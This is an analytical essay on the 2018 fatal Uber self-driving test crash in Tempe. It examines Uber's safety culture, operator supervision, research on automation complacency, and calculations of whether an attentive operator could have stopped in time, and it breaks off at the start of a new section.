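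Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at video of Vasquez before the crash, and her supervisor did not report having reviewed any. No colleague had ever reported her, and she had a clean disciplinary record and a performance bonus. Uber considered her a good operator without knowing what she did in the car. It is unknown whether she spent a third of her earlier drives looking down, as she did on the last one. If she did, a manager could have found out by watching a few minutes of video from almost any of them.

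Eleven other cameras on each car recorded its surroundings, and Uber staff regularly watched segments of that footage to develop the software. The company was therefore able to study what its cars recorded, but it gave more attention to footage of the road than to footage of the safety drivers.

Barentine told Wired that managers' regular checks, ride-alongs with operators and improvement plans for weak performers all seemed to fall away as the programme grew. Tempe had one supervisor for every sixteen operators. Another supervisor said managers did not watch operators in real time because they did not want operators to think they were being spied on. That was a decent motive, and employees do tend to resent surveillance. But Uber relied instead on operators to report themselves and one another, and then removed the second operator, who was in the best position to notice a colleague's inattention.

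### No one in charge of safety

At the time of the crash, the self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no operational safety division. It had a technical team for system safety, but nobody whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, had that duty in addition to their main job. The unit had no formal safety plan and no standard document setting out who was responsible for assessing which risks. The NTSB reproduces the unit's list of company values, which includes "We make bold bets" and the idea that failure "makes us smarter".

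Uber also had no fatigue policy beyond the February 2018 reminder to supervisors. It had a drug-testing policy but mostly did not follow it. Uber gave pre-employment drug tests only to operators who had started by May 2017, the month before it hired Vasquez.

Not all of these gaps bear on the crash. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and drugs as factors in Vasquez's driving, so a better policy on either would not have helped Herzberg. The Board treated the gaps in those policies as symptoms of a company that wrote rules and did not follow up on them. The phone ban fits the same pattern, but the failure to follow up on it is directly connected to the crash. The Board concluded that the poor safety culture had contributed "specifically to the vehicle operator's extended distraction".

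Poor safety culture is a vague cause, because it is easy to find after a death but hard to say what would have happened under a better one. Uber had also shown some interest in safety before the crash. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics*, it approached the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in 2017 about developing a framework for the safety of automated vehicles. But Uber could not have used a framework for measuring whether a finished car is safe to check whether its operators were watching the road.

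### The race for miles

The self-driving industry usually judged a programme's health by the number of miles it drove in autonomous mode. Employees told Wired that throughout 2017 Uber's leaders wanted the operators to "crush miles". Barentine called the targets "pretty purposely outrageous goals". By late 2017 Uber was boasting of 84,000 miles a week. The fleet drove the loop on which Herzberg died 50,000 times, a total of more than half a million miles. A former employee in Pittsburgh who reviewed the incidents that operators flagged said he was baffled by the number of laps.

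Mileage targets could make the testing less safe. They favoured one operator per car and left managers less time to check on anyone. They may also have discouraged operators from intervening, because the industry gave most credit for miles that a car drove without human help. Uber conceded in a November 2018 safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", according to Business Insider. Several employees also complained of bonuses for hitting milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had ended them.

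On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager, made many of these complaints in an email. The Information, which published the email that December, reports that he sent it to Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, to Jon Thomason, its vice president of software, and to five other executives and lawyers. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's poor behaviour or the technology. He complained that a car had been damaged roughly every other day in February and that Uber "shouldn't be hitting things every 15 ...", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018).

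According to Smart Cities Dive, he also said that operators had to take control every one to three miles, and that Uber had been slow to investigate some incidents, including one in which a car drove along a sidewalk. He urged the company to put a second operator back in every car and to cut the fleet dramatically. He also called for "a culture rooted in safety" (Fortune, 2018).

The email is strong evidence that senior people had been told about the danger of using one operator per car, but weaker evidence that they ignored the warning, because five days is not long to reorganise a fleet. The unease among Barentine's colleagues in the autumn is better evidence that warnings were ignored, although it is not clear how far up the company people knew about it. Business Insider reports that a lead safety driver also wrote to Meyhofer a couple of days before the crash with a long list of grievances,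 the main one being the loss of the second operator.

Miller's figures are hard to match with Uber's records. At 84,000 miles a week, a collision every 15,000 miles means five or six collisions a week. But according to the NTSB, Uber's records list only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about eighteen months. The Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two of them. It hit a bent bollard in a bicycle lane in one, and a parked car in the other after the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Miller may have been counting scrapes that happened while people were driving manually, or Uber's records may have been incomplete. His claim about takeovers must also be an average over very different drives, since the ADS asked Vasquez to take over only once in almost two laps of an 11-mile loop.

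Miller blamed the operators as well as the company. He thought some had too little training and that Uber kept people on after repeated mistakes. His email therefore gives some support to the view that operators were neglecting their duty, although Uber was responsible for hiring, training and dismissing them. He left the company that month and later became chief safety officer at a firm that makes driver-assistance systems for trucks, which gives him a commercial reason to doubt full self-driving. The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) reports that he still believed chasing test miles mostly reduced public safety.

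### Whether the managers were complacent too

Vice Chairman Landsberg, in his concurring statement to the NTSB report, argued that Uber's management had made the same mistake as its operator, Vasquez. She had completed the loop 73 times without trouble and stopped watching the road. Uber saw that "everything was going so well" and decided it no longer needed a second person in the car. Landsberg called both "automation complacency." He also wrote "Trust but verify!" about the cameras that had gone unwatched.

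A company can grow complacent about its staff as well as its machines. Uber's managers did not look at the operator's video because she had no complaints against her and no recorded violations, much as she did not look at the road because the car nearly always drove itself properly. It seems inconsistent to treat her failure as a personal lapse and theirs as a background condition.

But it may let the managers off too lightly. Vasquez had little reason to expect a failure on that loop, whereas her employers had plenty. According to Business Insider, leaders of the software teams heard about hundreds of problems every week, and engineers knew that the car had trouble predicting where pedestrians would go. Uber's own drills had included jaywalkers. If these accounts are right, the managers knew that the car was unreliable and relied on one person to make up for it. That looks more like a decision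 to accept a risk, borne mostly by people crossing the road, than like complacency.

A technical programme manager at Uber made a similar charge in a recorded call to the Tempe detective leading the investigation. Wired reports that the manager said Uber had ignored risks in its hurry to put cars on the road, and was "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". The manager is anonymous, like most of Business Insider's sources, but their agreement has some credibility because the NTSB found much the same gaps from documents and interviews.

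### Uber's replies and repairs

Uber responded publicly to most of these reports by talking about the future. When The Information published Miller's email, the company said that the whole team was focused on returning to the road "safely and responsibly", according to a BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline. Khosrowshahi was franker inside the company. When employees asked him at a staff meeting about the infighting and dysfunction that Business Insider had described, he told them several times that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

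Its actions were a fuller reply. Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, reviewed its own practices and hired an outside firm to review its safety culture. It started again on 20 December 2018, with two people in each car and a system that monitored the driver's attention in real time. The technical changes that bear on emergency braking were these:

| | March 2018 | From December 2018 |
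|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and AEB while the ADS drives | Off | On |
| Delay before emergency braking | 1 second | None |
| Hard braking to soften an unavoidable crash | No | Yes |
| Limit on jerk (metres per second cubed) | 5 | 20 |
| Top speed in testing | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber also set up a separate safety department under a new head with long experience in safety, moved operator training into it, and gave any employee the right to ask for testing to stop. It began building a formal safety management system like those airlines use, and expected this to take four or five years. The NTSB praised these changes and recommended only that Uber finish putting the system in place.

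The repair involving Volvo's system is good evidence that Uber should have acted sooner, because the fix was a change of radar frequency and an agreement about priority. The removal of action suppression is weaker evidence. Uber reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, but only for cars that never went faster than 25 mph. A car at that speed needs less than a third of the stopping distance it needs at 45 mph, so it has to brake in an emergency much less often. The result does not show that Uber could have removed the delay safely on Mill Avenue.

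### How the missing safeguards depended on one another

The case against Uber rests on the combined effect of its decisions, some of which mattered much more than others. Uber's defenders can partly justify each decision on its own. Other companies' software also makes mistakes, one trained person can watch a road, and a one-second delay before braking can prevent a needless pile-up.

Action suppression, the delay in Uber's emergency response, mattered only because Volvo's City Safety system was off. In Volvo's simulation, City Safety began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency, so the car would already have been braking when the delay began. Even without the delay, Uber's software would have recognised the danger too late and braked too gradually to match City Safety in the simulation. If one technical decision deserves to be singled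 out, it is switching off City Safety without an equal replacement.

Uber's failure to review the in-car video mattered more after it removed the second operator. When two people shared a car, each could see what the other was doing, so a manager who skipped the video missed little. Once operators worked alone, the video was the only regular way to check on them. The NTSB found that removing the second operator had "exacerbated" the effects of weak oversight.

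The lack of a safety division may explain why Uber did not see how its other decisions combined to create a danger, though it did not put Herzberg in danger by itself. One engineer told Business Insider that a team might not know that another had disabled a feature, because "they only know their piece." One group turned off Volvo's automatic braking to solve a radar problem, another wrote the delay to prevent false alarms, and Uber wanted to run more cars when it chose to use one operator. Each group could assume that someone else was still protecting pedestrians, and a safety manager would have had the job of checking.

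If an attentive operator would have stopped in time, all these decisions mattered only because Vasquez was looking down. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentary on the Business Insider investigation, mainly blames the lack of both a good safety driver and a good protocol for safety drivers. It treats the software's flaws as secondary, since every prototype makes dangerous mistakes. That seems right about the software, which was in Tempe because it was unfinished. It also means that Uber's strongest defence, that it had hired someone to catch those mistakes, depends on whether a person could be expected to do so alone, for hours, in a car that rarely required intervention.

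## The case that the job was beyond human attention

Research on how people supervise machines gives good reason to doubt that operators can pay attention in the way Uber's defence requires. On this account, the failure lay in the job itself, because Uber asked for a kind of attention that people are bad at giving, and one of its operators would eventually fail to give it.

The claim that the job was beyond human attention can mean that hardly anyone in Vasquez's seat would have been watching the road that night, or only that some of the hundreds of operators working thousands of hours were bound to stop watching. A full defence of Vasquez requires the first claim, but the research supports the second much better.

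### How attention drifts

An operator chooses where to look many times a minute, mostly without thinking about it. Looking at the road is useful only if the car is about to make a mistake that she can correct. On her first drives she does not know how often that happens, so she looks at the road often. Each uneventful lap lowers her estimate and therefore the expected value of looking. A screen or her own thoughts remain as interesting as before, so she gives them more of her attention.

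In an ordinary car, a driver who looks down for four seconds drifts towards the kerb, gets a fright and watches more carefully for the next few miles. A self-driving car stays in its lane whether or not anyone is watching. When Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds on Mill Avenue, one lap before the crash, a car at 45 mph would have covered about a third of a mile. Nothing went wrong, so she may have learned that looking down was safe.

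A lap took about 23 and a half minutes, or some 280 five-second intervals. If the car made one dangerous mistake every 75 laps, a five-second look away from the road would coincide with a mistake about once in 21,000 times. An operator could look away hundreds of times a shift for months before doing so during a mistake.

An operator who looks away from the road is not necessarily foolish. She may be right that the car seldom makes a dangerous mistake. Looking is still worthwhile because a mistake could kill someone, but she has never seen that happen. People also do not seem to decide where to look by calculation, or even to know where they have looked. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, told Wired that he had no memory of typing on his phone in a moving car until managers showed him the video.

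### What the experiments found

The NTSB cites evidence of automation complacency from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also cites *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reports the first experiments to measure the effect. Forty participants used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They had to do a manual tracking task and a fuel-management task while overseeing an automated routine that watched for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

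The experimenters defined the routine's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. They kept this constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched it between the two every ten minutes for others. After about twenty minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one.

The constant routines included poor ones, so carelessness seems to depend on how predictable the automation is, and not only on how good it is. That is relevant to Uber, whose system was far from finished but may still have behaved much the same from one lap to the next.

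When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable.

This weakens the case for excusing Vasquez, because her job was close to a single task. The car did the steering, braking and navigating, and apart from an occasional tap on the tablet, she only had to watch. The laboratory evidence suggests that a person with nothing else to do should watch well for at least half an hour, and that complacency appears when something competes for attention. If the Board is right about the phone, Vasquez introduced the competing task herself. The participants who missed failures were busy with work that the experimenters had given them, so their lapses do not show that a dependable machine leads people to take up something forbidden.

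The NTSB noted in its report that complacency is lower in simple tasks, but it treated Vasquez's distraction as typical complacency without asking whether watching a road counts as a simple task.

But half an hour at a simulator is very different from months of evening shifts. People who only have to watch tend to find something else to do, so they may soon take on a second task. Google saw this in 2013, when it let employees commute in its self-driving prototypes. The comparison is limited because they were commuters rather than people paid to supervise a test, but their only assigned task was to watch the road and be ready to take over. According to Wired, they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept on the highway, and Google ended the experiment within weeks.

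In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit the workload, so someone with little to do has less attention available when something happens. If they are right, taking away Vasquez's phone would not have solved the problem. But the theory does not fit well with Parasuraman and colleagues' single-task result, in which the people given the least to do detected failures very well.

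### Complacency and the vigilance decrement

Complacency is easy to confuse with the vigilance decrement, but the two lead to different expectations about this crash. The decrement builds up during a session, eases with rest, and can occur without automation. Complacency depends on what an operator has come to expect of a machine, so she can already be complacent when her shift starts.

The University of York's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?* reports, based on discussions with cognitive psychologists and automotive experts, that someone in the Uber operator's role can concentrate for 10 to 30 minutes at most. This is expert opinion rather than a measurement, and it sounds low for a job that some people did for months. But if it is even roughly right, the four and a half hours Uber allowed before a required break was far too long to expect an operator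 to stay attentive. Even the stricter rules Uber adopted after the crash allowed two hours in the driver's seat before a mandatory break.

However, the vigilance decrement explains Vasquez's behavior poorly. She had been on public roads for 39 minutes when the car hit Herzberg, longer than the limit York's experts suggested, but she took the 26.5-second look after only about 15 minutes. The television stream also started early, which counts against fatigue from monitoring the road.

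Complacency can explain it, because she had completed 72 earlier laps. Complacency is also harder to cure, because a break may refresh a tired watcher but does not change what she expects the car to do. Practice does not seem to help much either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices.

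Aviation offers more evidence, though it is messier. A 1994 NTSB review, described in CityLab's *Self-Driving Uber Investigation Reveals Handoff Problem* (2018), found inadequate monitoring in 31 of 37 serious accidents on US airlines between 1978 and 1990. Crews failed to cross-check instruments, confirm inputs or speak up about errors. Cockpits were becoming more automated in those years, but some of these lapses may not have involved automation. A study of accidents also leaves out the flights on which crews monitored well, so it can't show how common poor monitoring is in general.

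### How reliable Uber's car was

The theory assumes that the machine seldom fails, or at least seems dependable to the person watching it. Vasquez had reason to think Uber's car was dependable. She had completed the route 73 times, the fleet had completed it about 50,000 times, and on the night of the crash the car had prompted her to take over only once.

Uber's accident records would also have reassured anyone worried about the car hitting people. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents, none of which involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passing pedestrian vandalised it while it was stopped.

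Some of the rear-end crashes may have happened because the ADS braked unnecessarily. An operator who learned from incidents like these would come to expect the car to stop too readily, but Herzberg was killed because it failed to brake when it needed to.

The main evidence that Uber's car was unreliable is how often people had to take over from it. International Business Times' *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* describes several measures Uber used. One was the miles driven between interventions of any kind. Another counted only "critical" interventions, in which the driver acted to avoid harm or damage, and a third tracked "bad experiences" such as harsh braking.

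The press twice reported figures for interventions of any kind. In March 2017 Recode, a technology news site, obtained internal documents that Morris (2017) summarised for Fortune, and BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* gave separate figures for two Arizona routes. A year later, days after the crash, the New York Times story *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018) reported on another hundred pages of company documents.

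| Period | Where | Miles per intervention | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of January 2017 | Uber's test fleet | 0.9 | Morris |
| Week ending 8 March 2017 | Uber's test fleet | 0.8 | Morris |
| Early March 2017 | Scottsdale Road, Arizona | 0.67 | BuzzFeed News |
| Early March 2017 | ASU loop, Arizona | 1.3 | BuzzFeed News |
| March 2018 | Arizona | Struggling to meet a target of 13 | Wakabayshi |

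The 13 miles was a target, not a measured average, so the real figure in March 2018 was probably lower. The New York Times compared it with Waymo's average of nearly 5,600 miles in California. That comparison overstates the gap because Waymo's California reports left out routine disengagements, which numbered many thousands a year, as BuzzFeed News pointed out about an earlier year's figures.

Even at an average of 13 miles between interventions, Uber's car failed fairly often. At the pace of Vasquez's last trip, 13 miles took about 27 minutes, so an operator would have taken over a little less than once a lap. Over the 152 hours that Vasquez had spent supervising in autonomous mode, she would have taken over more than 300 times. (In his email, Robbie Miller put takeovers at one every one to three miles, which would mean thousands.) Her quiet final trip is consistent with the 13-mile average.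 She covered roughly 20 miles that night, and if interventions came at random at that average, about half of such trips would include no more than one.

### Dependable on the loop, immature overall

Both descriptions of the car can be true because most interventions had little to do with danger. Morris notes that the 2017 figures included takeovers for problems as minor as misread lane markings. BuzzFeed News reported that in the same period Uber's cars covered 449 miles on one loop without a critical intervention. Operators on that loop could have taken over hundreds of times without preventing an accident.

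That kind of work keeps people busy, but it trains them to respond to errors with obvious cues, such as a sudden jolt of the brakes, a drift towards a lane line or an alarm. The car that killed Herzberg gave no such cue until it was too late. It held its lane, kept close to the speed limit and drove smoothly towards her. An operator could be well practised at takeovers and still have no experience of a failure that she could detect only if she was already looking at the road.

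Driving the same loop also hides faults that the loop doesn't trigger. The New York Times reported that Uber's cars had trouble in construction zones and beside tall vehicles such as big rigs. A route with few of either would make the software look better than it was. Uber had mapped the kerbs, signals and road markings in advance, so mainly the traffic and the people changed from lap to lap.

Few people walked where the crash happened. At the NTSB's request, Tempe counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours along about 500 feet of Mill Avenue, on a day when a nearby musical event had probably raised the numbers. Even if all 66 pedestrians had crossed the northbound lanes, taking ten seconds each, there would have been a pedestrian in the road for only 11 minutes of the day. On those assumptions, Vasquez would have encountered a pedestrian crossing there about once in 73 passes, if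 at all.

She and other operators did say that they routinely met jaywalkers, so most of those encounters must have been elsewhere. It is not known how the car behaved in them. The ADS could predict that someone would cross mid-block as long as it kept labelling them a pedestrian, so it may have handled many of these people properly. If it did, those encounters would have made operators more confident in the car's handling of jaywalkers, which was poor.

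A run of clean laps is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If none of Vasquez's first 72 laps produced a dangerous mistake, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 25 laps, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The fleet's 50,000 laps are much better evidence, but Uber kept changing the software, so the early laps tested a different system from the one that hit Herzberg.

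Some operators noticed that it became harder to concentrate as the cars improved. One in Pittsburgh told Wired that it had been easier in the "wild bronco" days, when the cars misbehaved often and dramatically. Ian Bennett, who worked there from 2016 to 2017, told CityLab that it is hard to stay fully vigilant when "nothing crazy happens with the car for months." During part of his time in the job, the fleet needed help about every mile. If his memory is accurate, he grew complacent even though the car constantly made small errors, because it hardly ever made a frightening one.

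By March 2018 the cars may have been going ten times as far between interventions as a year earlier, although Uber may have counted interventions differently. This improvement may have made the cars harder to supervise. In early 2017 an operator had a reason to look up every couple of minutes, but in 2018 an operator could go most of a lap without a reminder that the software could fail.

### The moral crumple zone

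If Uber set a task that people cannot do, it seems unfair to blame the person doing it when something went wrong. Elish (2019) opens *Moral Crumple Zones* with the Tempe crash and uses the title term for people who are blamed for a system's failure when they had only limited control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human can absorb the moral and legal blame and so protect the reputation of the technology. Designers may set this up deliberately, but it can also happen by accident.

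One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators, misled by their other readings, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she points out that the plant's managers had spent weeks ignoring problems with the pipe where the trouble started.

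When Uber's test cars ran red lights in San Francisco in December 2016, the company at first blamed one of its human drivers, but it emerged the following February that the automated system had been at fault (Morris, 2018, *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*). Three days after Herzberg's death, Uber's representatives met police and federal investigators in Tempe. According to Wired, they said that the software had recognised Herzberg but had done nothing to avoid her, and that avoiding her was Vasquez's job.

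The comparison with Three Mile Island fails on one important point. The plant's operators were paying attention but had bad information, while Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a working brake pedal, and could take over at any time. Elish's description fits her only if this control was nominal, because nobody could sustain the attention needed to use it. The moral crumple zone is therefore a good account of what follows for blame if the job was beyond human attention, but not separate evidence that it was.

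The concept is better supported as a description of how blame shifted. Within a day of the crash, experts were criticising Arizona's lax regulation. After police released the streaming records in June 2018, Wired reports, the media's attention moved from Uber to Vasquez, and one headline led with her criminal record. Neither her record nor the programme she had streamed had anything to do with why the software failed to recognise a pedestrian.

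### The operators who were never caught

There is no evidence that most of Uber's operators did what Vasquez did. Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Even if all 18 had worked in Tempe, they would have been only 7 per cent of the 254 operators there. If the job were truly beyond human attention, far more operators should have failed at it.

Some colleagues made the same objection more bluntly. Flavio Beltran, who designed the "It can wait" posters, lost his job after he photographed a contrail from the driver's seat. When Wired asked whether his lapse was really so different from Vasquez's, he said it was, and described hers as "going above and beyond not doing your job".

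Managers checked so little video that 18 is only a minimum for the number of operators who used their phones. Two dismissed operators told CityLab (2018) that the working conditions had led to fatigue and dangerous temptations. One, whom Uber had fired for using his phone in a moving car, said he had logged 30,000 to 40,000 safe autonomous miles. Both men had an interest in blaming the conditions, just as Beltran had an interest in distinguishing himself from Vasquez.

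The intervention figures are a better test of the operators' attention than anyone's recollection. In late 2017 the fleet was covering 84,000 miles a week. At the target rate of one intervention every 13 miles, operators would have taken over about 6,500 times a week, and more often if the cars fell short of the target. Yet Uber's records show test cars in autonomous mode striking something only twice in eighteen months. Many of the takeovers were trivial and some followed an alarm, but a workforce that had stopped paying attention could not have produced that record.

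The strong claim, that people simply could not do the job, looks wrong. The weaker one is still tenable, because the operators succeeded mostly with obvious errors. Uber's published incident totals do not include how often the car headed for someone without warning and an operator who was already watching stopped it, so nobody can say how Vasquez's colleagues would have done on Mill Avenue. The research gives good reason to expect that operators would look away for a few seconds at a time and that an accident would eventually happen, but much less reason to think an ordinary operator would have spent a third of the drive looking down.

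## Whether an attentive operator could have stopped in time

If no operator could have stopped in time, Vasquez failed in her duty by looking away but did not cause Herzberg's death. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Marc Green, a human-factors specialist, thinks even an attentive operator would probably have hit her. They differ by about a second on how soon an operator would have braked after Herzberg came into view.

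### The stopping calculation

The NTSB considered two moments when an attentive operator might first have noticed Herzberg. The first was 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car's radar detected her about 350 feet ahead. She was 10 feet out from the median kerb, and nothing blocked the view from the driver's seat. But the car was at the end of a bend, about to come out from under a highway overpass, and drivers on a bend do not usually scan outside their own lane. The second was 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened. The car was then about 243 feet away, and Herzberg had just entered the lane to its left, where an attentive driver would normally be looking.

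Measuring the available time from the later moment may favor the operator. The bend has a radius of 3,280 feet, and the Board says that someone who sees only part of it might not notice the curve.

Using the 0.92 g of braking that police had measured there, the Board calculated that an operator braking as hard as possible could have stopped in time by starting to brake within 3.5 seconds of the first detection, or within 1.9 seconds of the end of the bend. It summarized this as 2 to 4 seconds to detect Herzberg and respond.

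Both limits look too short. A car's stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 44 mph, v is 64.5 feet per second, and 0.92 g is 29.6 feet per second squared:

64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

Subtracting the 70-foot braking distance from 243 feet leaves 173 feet, which the car would cover at full speed in 2.7 seconds. The same calculation from 350 feet gives 4.3 seconds. The Board's limits are each 0.8 seconds shorter, apparently because it subtracted braking time, as if the car kept going at 44 mph until it stopped. A footnote in its report gives the time needed to stop as 2.1 seconds. Subtracting that from 5.6 seconds gives exactly 3.5, one of the Board's limits, and subtracting it from 3.9 gives 1.8, within a tenth of a second of the other. A car that brakes steadily averages half its starting speed, so it needs only half the distance this method assumes.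 The mistake favours Vasquez because it makes the crash look harder to avoid than it was.

Brakes also take a moment to reach full force. If the force builds steadily over 0.4 seconds, the car travels about 13 feet further before stopping, and the limit after the bend falls from 2.7 seconds to 2.5. The police figure is an average, so it may already include some of this delay. The table below allows for the 0.4-second buildup and shows what would have happened at different perception-response times (the time from when the operator could see the hazard to when she started braking).

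| Perception-response time | Clock starts at the end of the bend (243 feet) | Clock starts at first detection (350 feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 second | Stops 95 feet short | Stops 202 feet short |
| 1.5 seconds | Stops 63 feet short | Stops 170 feet short |
| 2.5 seconds | Reaches her at about 7 mph | Stops 105 feet short |
| 3.0 seconds | Hits her at about 30 mph | Stops 73 feet short |

Whether an operator could have stopped in time depends more on when they noticed Herzberg than on how quickly they reacted. An operator who noticed her when the radar first detected her could take three seconds to react and still stop with more room to spare than one who noticed her after the bend and reacted in 1.5 seconds.

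The figures in the table also apply only if the operator brakes as hard as the car can. At 0.5 g, a firm but not extreme stop, the stopping distance is 129 feet and the limit after the bend falls to about 1.6 seconds. A driver who was unsure what she was seeing might well have braked like that at first.

On the other hand, the car did not have to stop, because Herzberg was still walking. Both of her bicycle's tyres left marks on the front bumper, so the bicycle lay across much of the car's width, and she needed about six more feet to get clear. At her pace that would have taken roughly a second. (Green puts her average speed at 6.3 feet per second, but he assumes that the turn lane she crossed was as wide as the through lanes. The NTSB's measurements leave only about ten feet for each turn lane, which makes her speed about 5.6 feet per second.)

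Slowing just enough to let Herzberg pass would have helped an operator who braked early and gently. Braking at 0.3 g, the operator would have had to start within 0.4 seconds of the end of the bend to stop before reaching Herzberg, but had about a second if she only needed to let Herzberg pass. Volvo's simulated automatic braking avoided most of its collisions in this way. An operator who braked late and hard would have gained little, because a car braking at 0.92 g arrives a second late only if it has almost stopped.

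Vasquez looked up about one second before impact, when the car was roughly 60 feet from Herzberg. Even if she had braked fully at that instant, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 12 or 13 mph. She turned the wheel just under a second after looking up and braked after 1.7 seconds. Neither response is especially slow. If she had started reacting at the end of the bend and braked 1.7 seconds later, she would have stopped about 50 feet short of Herzberg. But when she looked up, the danger was close and unmistakable, and the impact itself may have prompted her to brake, so she might have reacted more slowly to a distant figure in the next lane.

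### How visible Herzberg was

These calculations assume that an operator could see Herzberg when the car came out of the bend. In Uber's dashcam video, she emerges from the dark only about two seconds before impact, her white shoes first and then the rims of the bicycle's wheels. If the road had looked that dark to an operator, they would have had well under a second to react, and hardly anyone could have stopped in time. The Tempe police chief's early remark that the crash would have been hard to avoid was plausible based on the video alone.

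The road was lighter than the video suggests. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night in the days after the crash and found visibility "considerably greater". They thought the night conditions and the camera's resolution and lens quality made the recording an unreliable guide to what Vasquez could have seen. Nobody seems to have found a fuller explanation. According to Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019), Wolf Technical Services, an Indiana firm that studied the lighting for the Tempe police, could not work out why the video was "so underexposed". The newspaper's GoPro footage from about a week after the crash shows a brighter road, but this is weak support because a GoPro can also misrepresent the light.

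Tempe police tested visibility on 22 March 2018, four days after the crash, starting at 10 p.m. under the same street lighting. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, stood at points along Herzberg's likely path with a bicycle at her left side. Another officer drove the Uber car towards her at 5 mph and reported seeing her from 637 feet away, when she was just off the median kerb.

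A car going 44 mph takes nearly ten seconds to cover 637 feet, which would be ample time to stop. But the officer driving in the test knew to look for a pedestrian and, at 5 mph, had almost a minute and a half to do so over the same distance. The NTSB also notes that the test did not reproduce the relative positions of the car and Herzberg. The test showed that a person could see her from far enough away to stop, but not how soon someone who did not expect her, in a car going about nine times as fast, would have noticed her.

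Wolf measured the light in July 2019 and reported that it was two to three times what a driver with normal sight needs to make out colour and fine detail. It concluded that Vasquez could have recognised a person walking across the road from 1,700 feet, even with the headlights off, according to Phoenix New Times. That distance has little bearing on the crash, because the car would have taken 26 seconds to cover it and Herzberg, at her walking pace, stepped off the median only about seven seconds before impact.

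Wolf also concluded that every street lamp there was working that night. But according to the NTSB, responding officers found that one of the six nearest lamps was out, on the left side and 158 feet beyond the crash site. The discrepancy probably makes little difference, because the closest lamp on each side was working and less than 60 feet from the point of impact.

Herzberg was still not easy to notice. She wore a dark coat and blue jeans, and her bicycle had no reflectors on its wheels. Its small headlight pointed across the road, not at the car. Green adds that the bicycle's red frame would have been hard to see in dim light. All this could have delayed a driver in noticing her, but the lighting evidence makes it hard to believe that an attentive person would have missed her until the last two seconds.

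### Green's objections to the police reconstruction

Green thinks the police badly misjudged both the sight distance and the reaction time because they ran misguided tests and applied standard formulas without understanding them. In *Death By Uber 3*, he says the question is whether avoiding Herzberg was "humanly probable", not whether it was humanly possible. He concludes that many ordinary drivers would have failed to avoid her because the light was poor and they would not have expected her to be there.

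The first reason is hard to reconcile with the lighting measurements, but the second is better. Arizona law requires pedestrians to yield when they cross outside a crosswalk, so a driver who saw a woman one lane over might have expected her to wait. But Uber had trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, so they had less excuse than most drivers for being surprised.

Green's main complaint is that the police ignored that people respond more slowly when supervising an automated car than when driving. He cites a 2009 simulator study by Merat and Jamson in which a vehicle appeared from the left three seconds before it entered the participant's lane. Manual drivers responded in about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising a highly automated car took about 2.4 seconds.

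But even a 2.4-second response, counted from the end of the bend with the same allowance for the brakes, would have stopped the car about five feet short of Herzberg. Green would probably reply that the absolute times vary with the conditions and that the 1.5-second gap is what matters. If an ordinary driver on Mill Avenue would have taken 1.5 seconds, adding the gap gives a supervisor 3 seconds, and the car hits Herzberg at about 30 mph. The study makes a collision plausible, but its result depends too much on the starting assumptions to support what Green calls the "inescapable conclusion" that a supervisor without an early alert is unlikely to avoid a crash.

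His argument also involves some double counting. Much of the research he cites concerns supervisors who stop paying attention. In a simulator study by Fu and colleagues (2020), people stayed vigilant and avoided pedestrians when the automation failed to detect some of them, but after a run in which it detected every pedestrian, most people hit the next one it missed. This is good evidence that reliable automation makes people less attentive. The Mill Avenue calculation, however, assumes an attentive operator and is meant to determine only whether supervising a car would have made her slower to act on what she saw.

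### Whether supervisors who see a hazard act on it

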